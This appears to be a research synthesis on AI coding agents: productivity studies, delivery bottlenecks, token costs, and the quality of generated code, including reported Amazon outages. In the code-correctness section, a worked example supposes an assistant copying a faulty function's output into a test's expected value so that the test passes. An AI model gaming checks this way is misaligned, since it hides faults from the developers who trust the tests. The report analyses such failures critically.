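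Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) partly test the second reason in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records to follow more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025. They compared each with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. Developers who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks gained less over the summer of 2025, then much more once Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. This supports the view that better models sustain the gain.

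The gains from older tools didn't always disappear, however. Developers who adopted Copilot's code completion in 2022 made 61% more commits in the first ten weeks and still made 36% more in weeks 21 to 30, although the model behind it hardly changed. The best-supported explanation for the Cursor result therefore remains that developers stopped using the tool. At Microsoft, anyone who tried an agent in the first week stayed in the group even after giving it up, so the 24% figure would have been lower if many developers had stopped.

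### When coding gets faster and delivery doesn't

Suppose a change takes ten days from request to release, a period called its lead time. Agreeing what to build takes two days, writing the code three, and review, testing and waiting for a release the other five. An agent that writes the code three times as fast cuts the three days to one. The change now takes eight days, so delivery is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast. In general, if coding makes up a share p of the lead time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

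1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 30%, even an agent that wrote code instantly would make delivery only 1.43 times as fast. The gain can also disappear entirely. If developers submit more changes and the same number of reviewers have to read them, each change waits longer, and two extra days in the queue bring the total back to ten.

Demirer and colleagues found this kind of loss at every stage between typing code and releasing software. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for code completion and for agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code. The middle column gives their model's predictions for code completion.

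| Weekly outcome per developer | Completion, measured | Completion, model | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| PRs created | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model treats each stage as a combination of two inputs, the output of the stage before and human effort, neither of which can easily replace the other. Code still needs someone to assemble, review and release it. With the values that best fit the completion data, and human effort held constant, the model comes to

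y = (0.75 · x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where x is the growth in the previous stage's output and y is the growth in this one's. A 228% rise in lines means x = 3.28, which gives y = 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back in as x gives 30% more commits, and so on down the column. If x grows without limit, y never exceeds 1.59. However much code a tool produces, the next stage can grow by at most 59% until people get more done there too.

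With agents, the increases in files, commits and PRs are about three times as large as this formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines, which suggests that agents also do some of the work at later stages. Agents that work on their own and submit complete PRs add a further increase. Developers with all three kinds of tool make about 180% more commits than before, but only about 30% more releases.

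Agents write wordier code, which inflates the first row, and the last row counts only developers who had already released something. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a software packaging tool that involves no AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker may have caused some of that rise, but the result is still a reason to discount the commit figures for AI tools somewhat.

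The extra releases have not brought in more users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attracts almost no users. This may be because the additional apps are poor, or because people need time to find them. The marketplace counts leave out software that companies write for internal use, which is much of what professional developers produce.

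### Review, testing and releases that fail

The largest survey on the subject comes from DORA, a Google research programme that has long studied how organisations deliver software. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to RedMonk (2025), 90% of them used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

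DORA measures throughput, which is how many changes a team delivers and how quickly, separately from instability, which is how often releases go wrong and need repair. Teams that used more AI had lower throughput in 2024 but higher throughput in 2025, and they had higher instability in both years. Of all the outcomes in the 2025 survey, individual effectiveness was most strongly linked to AI use, followed by instability. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they can't establish that AI caused the differences.

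One explanation, from DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is that developers produce more code than existing reviews, tests and release systems can handle. The effort that used to go into writing routine code now goes into checking code that looks right but may not be. DORA expects productivity to dip at first, then recover as teams improve their testing and release systems. Harvey, of the DORA team, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput rose before instability fell. The recovery is a forecast, and the 2025 survey still shows instability rising.

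Shipping more changes can cause more faults even if the code is no worse. If 2% of a company's changes cause a fault, 1,000 changes a month cause 20 faults and 2,000 cause 40, but the number of engineers on call to deal with them hasn't doubled.

Spotify's developers came to merge more than twice as many changes a month with AI, InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, the company's head of technology, Tyson Singer, blames the pace of change for the strain on quality in 2026 and says that "AI slop", or careless generated code, wasn't among the main problems. Spotify changed its testing and monitoring, increased its capacity to undo bad releases, adjusted which workloads take priority, and automated more maintenance. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't prove that the generated code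 was as good as the rest, but the controls Spotify added address the number of changes more than whether people or AI wrote them.

Spotify automated some kinds of code review before agents arrived. Its codebase was growing seven times faster than its engineering staff, so it built a system that makes the same routine update across thousands of components at once. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a total of more than 2.5 million merged maintenance PRs, most of which no human reviewed. This approach works for uniform changes that automatic tests can check, such as replacing an old library, but someone still has to judge whether a new feature does what customers want.

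Other companies also report large increases. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company, which sells monitoring software, raised its throughput 2.5 times while keeping its systems stable. In November 2026 an engineer at the company Imprint merged 170 PRs in seven days, 153 of them through its internal system for running agents. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) notes that about 150 went into the live system but weren't necessarily released to users, since a team can install new code and leave it switched off. Neither account has a comparison group, and both come from people who set out to raise the number of PRs.

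### Rewriting whole programs

Some of the largest gains in 2026 came from rewriting existing programs in another programming language. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

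Rewrites avoid most of the delays in ordinary development. Nobody has to work out what the program should do, because the old version already does it. An agent can run both versions on the same input and treat any difference as a fault, which replaces much of the human checking. The work also divides into many pieces that agents can handle in parallel. A new product has no old version to compare with, so these cases are weak evidence of how much faster a company can build one.

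### What the tokens cost

Companies usually pay for agents by the token, and an agent uses far more tokens than code completion. DORA's sample calculation is for a company with 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each a year. Licences and usage fees come to $330 a person, compared with $9,600 for training. Infrastructure and a 15% loss of productivity over the first three months bring the first-year cost to $8.4 million. DORA estimates the benefits at $11.6 million, nearly all from developers' time saved, for a return of 39%. It calls these figures highly uncertain. Google, which runs DORA, also sells AI tools and consulting.

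DORA's calculation depends heavily on usage costs. If each person used $500 worth of tokens a month instead of the $80 a year in its example, costs would rise by about $3 million and the first-year surplus would fall from $3.3 million to about $0.3 million.

Heavy users can cost far more. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* cites a Fortune report that the top user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that comes to about $1.4 million, or the yearly cost of eight engineers at DORA's rate. The AI bill for GitHub's rewrite was about $120,000, or the cost of one such engineer for eight months. If the work really would have taken a team a year or more, the tokens cost much less than the team would have.

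The 24% gain at Microsoft gives a rough ceiling on worthwhile AI spending for everyday work. If each extra PR is worth as much as an average one, an engineer who costs $176,000 a year and merges 24% more PRs produces about $42,000 more value a year. The company gains as long as that engineer's tokens and the extra reviewing cost less than about $3,500 a month. If the extra PRs are smaller or less useful than the rest, the ceiling is lower.

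## Why do the productivity figures disagree?

Freelancers using Copilot wrote a small web server in less than half the time it took those without it. The experienced developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI. Anthropic's average engineer contributes over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures can all be right because they come from different kinds of work and different generations of tools, and because the first two measure time and the third measures the amount of code.

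### Set exercises and everyday work

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 14 studies of programmers' productivity, published between 2022 and 2025, into one estimate. The studies include the JavaScript exercise, the Copilot trials at three companies, Google's trial, METR's first trial and the study of Cursor in open-source projects.

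Some of these studies measured minutes and others commits or lines of code, so Maier and colleagues converted every result to one unit, called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ s.

In this formula, s is the standard deviation, the typical distance between one result and the average, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small studies. The sign flips for completion times, so a positive g always means that AI helped. If programmers take 100 minutes on average to do a task, with a standard deviation of 40, a g of 0.33 means that AI saves about 13 minutes.

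The pooled estimate is 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The estimate is 0.73 for laboratory experiments, 0.19 for companies and 0.01 for open-source projects, and the last two are not clearly different from zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks make the tools look better than they are because those tasks, like the JavaScript exercise, are short and well defined.

Measuring the effects in g may exaggerate this contrast. If AI cuts the 100-minute task by 25%, g is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.63. For developers who merge an average of two PRs a week, with a standard deviation of two, a 25% gain is half a PR, so g is only 0.25. Output in real jobs tends to vary more than times on a set exercise, so the same percentage gain gives a smaller g.

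Study quality is a further complication. Maier and colleagues rated all seven laboratory studies as having a high risk of bias. Across all settings, results with a lower risk of bias average 0.08 and those with a higher risk average 0.50, though this difference could just about be chance. The laboratory results may be larger because the tasks are easier for AI or because the experiments are weaker, and these 14 studies can't separate the two explanations.

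The average is also a poor forecast for any one firm. Maier and colleagues estimate that chance explains only about 1% of the variation between results (I² = 99%), and that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% lie between −0.6 and 1.3, a range that includes serious harm and very large gains. The setting explains roughly a third of the variation. Programming language, experience and the choice of tool don't reliably explain any of it, though 16 results are too few to rule them out.

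As Maier and colleagues added newer studies, their pooled estimate hardly changed. They take this as a sign that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This evidence is weak because a running average changes slowly whatever the latest results, six of the 14 studies tested Copilot, and none tested the agents of 2026.

### Measured gains and reported gains

Researchers also differ in what they count. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and found 187 different markers, their term for anything a study counts, times or asks about. A typical paper used five. Even when studying how long a task takes, some researchers timed developers, some asked them whether they felt faster, and some drew their conclusions from interviews. A reader can tell whether two such studies found effects in the same direction, but usually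 not which effect was larger.

The choice of productivity marker also affects whether results are positive or negative. Among results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Among objective results, such as recorded times and counts of commits, 55% were positive and 14% negative. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. Disagreeing with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that a developer noticed no change or lost time. Wittig and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because several results often come from one paper. Counting only the direction of results also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a huge one.

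METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that measured the same gain for the same people with both a survey and an experiment. Developers in that trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. The trial covered one small group using early-2025 tools, so nobody knows how much to subtract from the gains reported in other surveys.

Surveys of time saved also conflict. In a survey of 3,500 developers and managers by Atlassian (2025), which sells software to development teams, 68% of developers reported saving more than ten hours a week with AI. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon, where about 60% of those who answered said Copilot saved them less than an hour a week. Yet 86% were satisfied with the tool. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite reporting savings of half an hour a week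 or less, while over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

When Atlassian repeated its survey in 2026, a smaller share of developers reported saving ten or more hours a week. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the share as 25%, and InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives it as 26%. In the same survey, 87% agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, but 72% reported more friction in the development process than before AI, and 65% reported extra work reviewing generated code.

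The tools improved a great deal between the two surveys, so they are unlikely to have caused the drop. Extra reviewing may be one cause. The second survey was also smaller and may have reached different people, and developers who have used AI for a year or two may no longer clearly remember what a week without it was like.

### Faster at which tasks?

Even an accurately measured speedup can be misleading, because people change what they work on when a tool makes some tasks faster. Economists call this substitution. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and PRs. Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time for a PR but doesn't help with documents, an engineer who still splits the day equally finishes four documents and eight PRs.

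This engineer's gain can be measured in three ways. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The employer cares about the value of the work, which rises by a percentage in between. If that value is √(documents × PRs), a formula that rewards doing some of both, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

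METR shows that the three measures always come in this order if people divide their time to produce the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped, so the order can fail in practice.

Productivity measures differ widely when AI makes a task so quick that people do it for the first time. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken him months and now takes minutes. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times more productive while economic growth stays modest.

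METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The respondents included 87 software engineers, but academics and doctoral students were the largest group. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One question asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. When METR used the same wording to ask about three dates, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

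METR had expected an even bigger gap between speed and value. Its example is an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. The academic's speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has no value.

The value figures are probably too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work it could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. It thought another person's agents were doing an impressive amount of useful work, but suspects the gain was more in quantity than in value.

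### From lines of code to total output

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person means for a researcher's output as a whole. Kwa gives this as a personal view, with which some colleagues disagree. The simplest version of the model is

Y = C^β × R^(1−β),

where Y is the value of everything the researcher produces, C is the amount of code and R is the rest of the work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. The weight β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If the rest of the work stays the same and the amount of code grows M times, total output grows M^β times.

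Kwa sets β, the weight on code, at one half, which is about the median of what people find reasonable when asked. An eightfold rise in code then gives √8, or 2.83, times the total output. With a weight of one quarter, the same rise gives only 1.7 times the output, since each doubling of code adds 19% instead of 41%. For the later figure of 45 times as much code, the model gives 6.7 times the output at a weight of one half and 2.6 times at one quarter. The rise in total output therefore can't be estimated well from the amount of code without a good estimate of β.

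METR's other two measures follow from the same model. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the gain on the old tasks is 1 ÷ (1 − β + β/s), the formula used earlier for lead times, and the gain on the new tasks is 1 − β + β × s.

| AI's speedup on code | Coding's share of time | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | half | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | half | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
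| 8 times | half | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.50 |
| 8 times | a quarter | 1.28 | 1.68 | 2.75 |

Three researchers could study the tool in the third row and correctly report gains of 1.8, 2.8 and 4.5 times.

One objection to the model is that researchers can't easily replace thinking with code. Kwa varied how well one can stand in for the other, and the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. If code were a poor substitute for thinking, researchers would have moved their time to other work, so they could have written eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. The time freed would then have raised the rest of their output. The estimate is this stable only when the rise in code is close to eightfold.

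The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, pull requests written with AI contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, which would shrink Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 times. Total output would then be about 2.1 times as high if code has a weight of one half, and 1.4 times if it has a weight of one quarter. The gain could be smaller if researchers write code they barely need, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, or spend more time on code because it has become fun. It could be larger if AI also helps with other work, which the model assumes it doesn't. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times.

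### Estimates from transcripts and pull requests

METR notes that, apart from its own two trials, the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier, while the most relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from improvements in the tools. Trials are slow, but agents record everything they do, and researchers can analyse those records within weeks.

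In one study, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read the code changes and a summary of each session, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent with the agent, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

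METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. They cover only the tasks people gave to Claude Code, which are the ones they expected it to help with. If a researcher works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then has four hours of meetings, the gain for the day is 2.5 times. That gain is on new tasks, and by Kwa's formula the gain in value would be 2 times. Some of the work also wouldn't have been done without AI. In a sample of eight PRs by one person, this was true of three and a half, which made up 47% of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI.

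The estimates of unaided time were usually too long. METR compared the language model's estimates with people's on 34 examples. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but more often higher than lower. The people in the study were also specialists, who would have finished faster than the generic engineer described in the instructions. The measured time also leaves out any time someone spends reading the agent's code without typing, even if they read for half an hour.

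The person with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's first trial gave developers one task at a time, so it may have missed a gain from working in parallel. But the extra tasks done in parallel may have been less valuable.

The research group Epoch AI adapted the method to PRs, which are public for many projects. It followed 41 core contributors to the repository for OpenAI's agent Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. Three language models estimated how long each merged PR would have taken one engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate and divided those hours among the days on which the contributor had worked on the PR. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work.

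The share a year earlier was 2%, but the data for that quarter included only 101 working days, so 2% was about two days. The rise from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 is better evidence because it compares 578 days with 844. It also fits the release of stronger models over the winter.

The trend in Epoch AI's estimates is more reliable than their level. On a typical PR, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days near the 24-hour line could fall on either side of it. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison over time, but the effect of code becoming wordier would not, because longer changes can look like more work. As in METR's study, Epoch AI estimated the time needed to reproduce what the contributors built. Without AI, they would have built less or something simpler, so Epoch AI also calls its result an upper bound.

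### What a firm would have to measure

A firm that wants to know its own productivity gain from AI has to define it first, and many don't. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, as Inside IT reports, 60% of developers said their employer treats the use of AI as a sign of productivity, and only 42% of managers believed they were measuring the right thing. AI use is an expense, and pull requests and lines of code are intermediate products. A better definition would be closer to what the firm sells or needs, such as features that customers use or faults that stay fixed.

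The firm could then use METR's inequality to put bounds on the gain. It would draw one sample from tasks it would do regardless of AI, such as repairs already promised to customers, and another from the tasks its developers choose now. It would randomly assign the tasks in each sample to be done with or without the agent. If developers choose their work sensibly, the gain in value would be at least the speedup on the first sample and at most the speedup on the second. Developers would have to finish every sampled task, including tedious ones assigned to be done without AI, because METR's second trial became unreliable when its participants held such tasks back.

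Randomising tasks instead of people matters most for a small firm, because it largely cancels out differences in skill between people. METR's first trial could only just detect an effect with 16 developers. Microsoft's Copilot trial had over a hundred times as many but gave only a rough estimate, partly because few of those invited used the tool.

Measured time should cover the whole job, including the time colleagues spend on review and on repairs after release. When a developer runs several agents at once, an hour of the developer's attention should count as one hour, as it did in METR's transcript study. METR recommends supplementing the trial by asking managers about the value of their teams' work, since managers may judge it with less bias than the developers do.

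A trial of this kind still misses slower effects. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at BNY Mellon and drew up six things to measure: how often developers need help from others, their frustration and mental effort, how many tasks they complete, how easily colleagues can review the code, their technical expertise, and their sense of owning the work. A firm can observe the first four within weeks. Expertise and ownership change over months or years, so the firm would have to measure them again long after the trial ends.

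## Is generated code correct, and can it be maintained?

Most productivity figures are counts of changes that developers finished or merged. A merged change can still be wrong or hard for the next developer to alter, and either problem uses up some of the time the assistant saved. An agent that runs its own code usually fixes the obvious crashes, but the remaining errors tend to be in code that looks right on a quick reading.

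### Errors that pass a quick look

Often the code runs well but does something slightly different from what the developer asked for. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 333 bugs in Python code from models such as CodeGen. The most common kinds were misread requests and missed corner cases (unusual inputs that need separate treatment). Developers also rated these two as the hardest to find and fix.

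Suppose an online shop has this rule: delivery is free if the customer spends £50 or more after any discount, and otherwise costs £4. An assistant writes a function to calculate the total, followed by two tests:

```python
def total_due(price, discount):
    delivery = 0 if price >= 50 else 4
    return price - discount + delivery

assert total_due(60, 5) == 55
assert total_due(30, 5) == 29
```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line. The error is that the function compares £50 with the price before the discount. This matters only when the discount takes an order below £50. A customer who buys £52 of goods with £5 off spends £47 and should pay £51 with delivery, but the function charges £47. A third test exposes the fault:

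```python
assert total_due(52, 5) == 51
```

Someone has to work out the correct value, 51, from the shop's rule. If an assistant instead runs the faulty function and copies its output, 47, into the test as the expected value, the test will pass now and fail when someone corrects the function.

Tests can also miss errors when they use mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the program. A test with a mock payment system that always accepts the payment can't show that the real system would refuse it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 48,000 agent commits in which 36% added or changed mocks, compared with 26% for people. Only 23% of the agents' commits changed test files, so the 36% is presumably a share of those.

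Duplicated code is harder to maintain. If the shop's basket page has its own copy of the delivery calculation, a developer who corrects only one copy leaves the other wrong. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also cite a finding that agents write more redundant code than people do, and that reviewers seldom object to the redundancy.

Otherwise reasonable code can be wrong if it ignores the project's conventions. If the shop stores every amount in whole pence, the function above gives free delivery on anything that costs 50p or more. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues found in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) that when reviewers stepped in before a merge, they mostly dealt with missing tests, build settings and project conventions, not with the core function.

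### What happens to agents' pull requests

Peralta and colleagues collected 9,799 PRs that agents had opened and people had commented on, in open-source projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Maintainers merged 63% of them. The researchers read 353 of the rejected PRs to learn why. In 36%, the code had clearly failed, meaning that a test broke or a reviewer wrote that it didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another PR or going inactive. For the remaining 33%, no reason was visible. Bad code explains about 53% of the rejections if the unexplained ones divide in the same way as the rest, and 69% if it explains all the unexplained ones.

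The researchers also read 364 merged PRs. In 79%, they saw no sign that anyone had requested or made revisions. In 15%, reviewers asked the agent to revise its work or corrected it themselves.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared pull requests from agents and people in 489 Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% of the 9,428 pull requests from agents and about 85% of those from people. Agents worked mainly on documentation, software dependencies and tests, which projects tend to merge readily, so the gap might be wider if both had done the same work. After allowing for differences between projects, the estimated chance of a merge ranged from 84% for Claude Code to 43% for Cognition's Devin.

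Those rankings depend heavily on where developers use each agent. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared 10,623 PRs from agents with 36,102 from people in the same 280 repositories, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. For the time a PR waits before someone merges or closes it, Russo calculated

ICC = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance between repositories and σ² is the variance among PRs in the same repository. An ICC (intraclass correlation) of 0.30 means that 30% of the variation lies between repositories. It was 0.30 for agents and 0.17 for people. For rejections, on a different scale, it was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people. Knowing the project therefore helps more in predicting what will happen to an agent's PR than to a person's.

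Part of this difference may arise before review, since agents' PRs also vary more in size between projects than people's do. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' PRs within two minutes, without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Such merges are weak evidence that the code is good.

### How merged code fares later

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code after it was merged. They studied 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, with an average of 170 commits by agents and 1,861 by people in each. For every added line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or removed it, and classified the purpose of that commit. They then estimated a hazard ratio, HR, in the model

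h_agent(t) = HR × h_human(t),

where h(t) is the rate at which lines that have lasted until day t are changed on that day. A ratio of 1.5 means that agents' lines are changed 50% faster than human lines of the same age. The estimates compare lines within the same repository and allow for the type of file.

Overall, agents' lines were about as durable as people's (ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but bug fixes changed agents' lines 51% faster (interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, were also more common for agents' code, but they were so rare that the interval runs from about half the human rate to three and a half times it. Static analysis, which scans code without running it, produced 14% more security warnings per line for agents' code.

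A bug fix can change correct lines next to faulty ones, so 4.0% is not the share of lines that contained a bug. Developers may give agents work that needs more correction, such as new features, and file type captures this difference only roughly. But some of the "human" code probably came from assistants that left no trace in the commit, which would make the measured gap too small.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reached a more favourable result for agents. They compared 2,275 merged PRs by agents with the same number by people, from the same projects and periods, and estimated which had introduced a bug. Agents' PRs introduced bugs slightly less often, though the difference was clear only in the last quarter of the period when each project used agents.

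Their method of tracing bugs is weak, however. It searches for commits with words such as "fix" in the message, then flags whichever earlier commits last changed the repaired lines. In an earlier test, only 39% of the commits that this software flagged had introduced the bug, and it missed a third of those that had. Such errors make real differences look smaller. If people's PRs introduced bugs 10% of the time and agents' PRs 15%, a method with that accuracy would flag about 17% of people's PRs and 20% of agents', so a rate 50% higher would appear only 16% higher.

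The PRs in this comparison also include a lot of documentation and other low-risk work, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues don't adjust for the type of task. Xia and Miller's larger study, which at least adjusts for file type, is better evidence that agents' code needs more repair. Neither study can show how the code will fare over several years.

### Can another developer work with it?

In late 2024, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly tested how easily a new developer can extend working code, which bug fixes reveal little about. Their study, *Echoes of AI*, had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter, but this phase wasn't randomised because the group consisted of people who already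 liked to use AI.

In the second phase, the researchers gave the solutions to 75 new developers, who had to extend the search again without any AI. Chance decided whether a developer received code written with AI or without it. The results for the two groups were:

| Outcome of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
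| Average code health, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

Code health is a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. It falls when a program finds patterns that make code harder to understand. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Chance could explain every difference in the table. A separate analysis found that code from habitual AI users led to slightly healthier code in the second phase, with a score 0.10 points higher.

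The average score hides some differences in how the code changed. Developers who received AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for those who received code written without AI. They also wrote long compound conditions more often. The other group more often passed loose numbers and pieces of text between functions, which also lowers the score.

The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation. Nearly half of the participants took breaks, so the researchers asked them to estimate their working time. The time result in particular is consistent with either a real advantage or a real disadvantage for AI-assisted code.

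The researchers passed on to the second phase only solutions that met the acceptance tests, which automatically check that the feature works. In the first phase, 20 people in the AI group and 23 in the other group started but never submitted a valid solution. The second phase therefore measures how easily developers can extend working code, not how often AI produces faulty code. Most participants in the AI group used completion or chat, and none gave the whole task to an agent. The application had about 2,500 lines, and each solution received at most one further round of changes. A problem that builds up over many changes, like the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found after projects adopted Cursor, would not have had time to appear.

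### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

Some faults reach customers. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages within a week. During the worst, which Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* puts at six hours, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times then reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. A follow-up article in Fortune (2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

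Amazon, however, says that only one of the outages discussed involved AI tools, and that AI wrote none of the code responsible. In that outage, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, checking generated code for bugs wouldn't have caught the error.

Amazon also disputes an earlier Financial Times report, described by GeekWire, that its own AI coding tools caused at least two outages at its cloud business, AWS. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon attributes the one incident it acknowledges to misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any tool, and denies that a second event affected AWS. It has nevertheless made peer review mandatory for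 access to live systems. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that, under the March briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

The reports rely on internal documents and an unnamed employee, and Amazon, which sells AI coding tools, has an interest in defending them. Even if every report is accurate, the outages don't show that AI makes changes riskier. If three-quarters of a company's changes involve AI and those changes are no riskier than the rest, about three-quarters of its outages will also involve AI. A fair comparison would need the number of changes made with and without AI and the share of each that failed. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper reports give those numbers.

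### Don't people write bad code too?

Generated code should be judged against human code, which also has bugs. In Xia and Miller's repositories, bug fixes changed 2.7% of people's lines within 180 days, compared with 4.0% of agents' lines. But agents also add more code. If a team writes 10,000 lines by hand and agents add another 10,000, bug fixes at those rates will change about 270 of the team's lines and 400 of the agents', or 670 in total. The team has twice as much code but about two and a half times as many lines to repair, and the extra code is worth having only if it does something useful.

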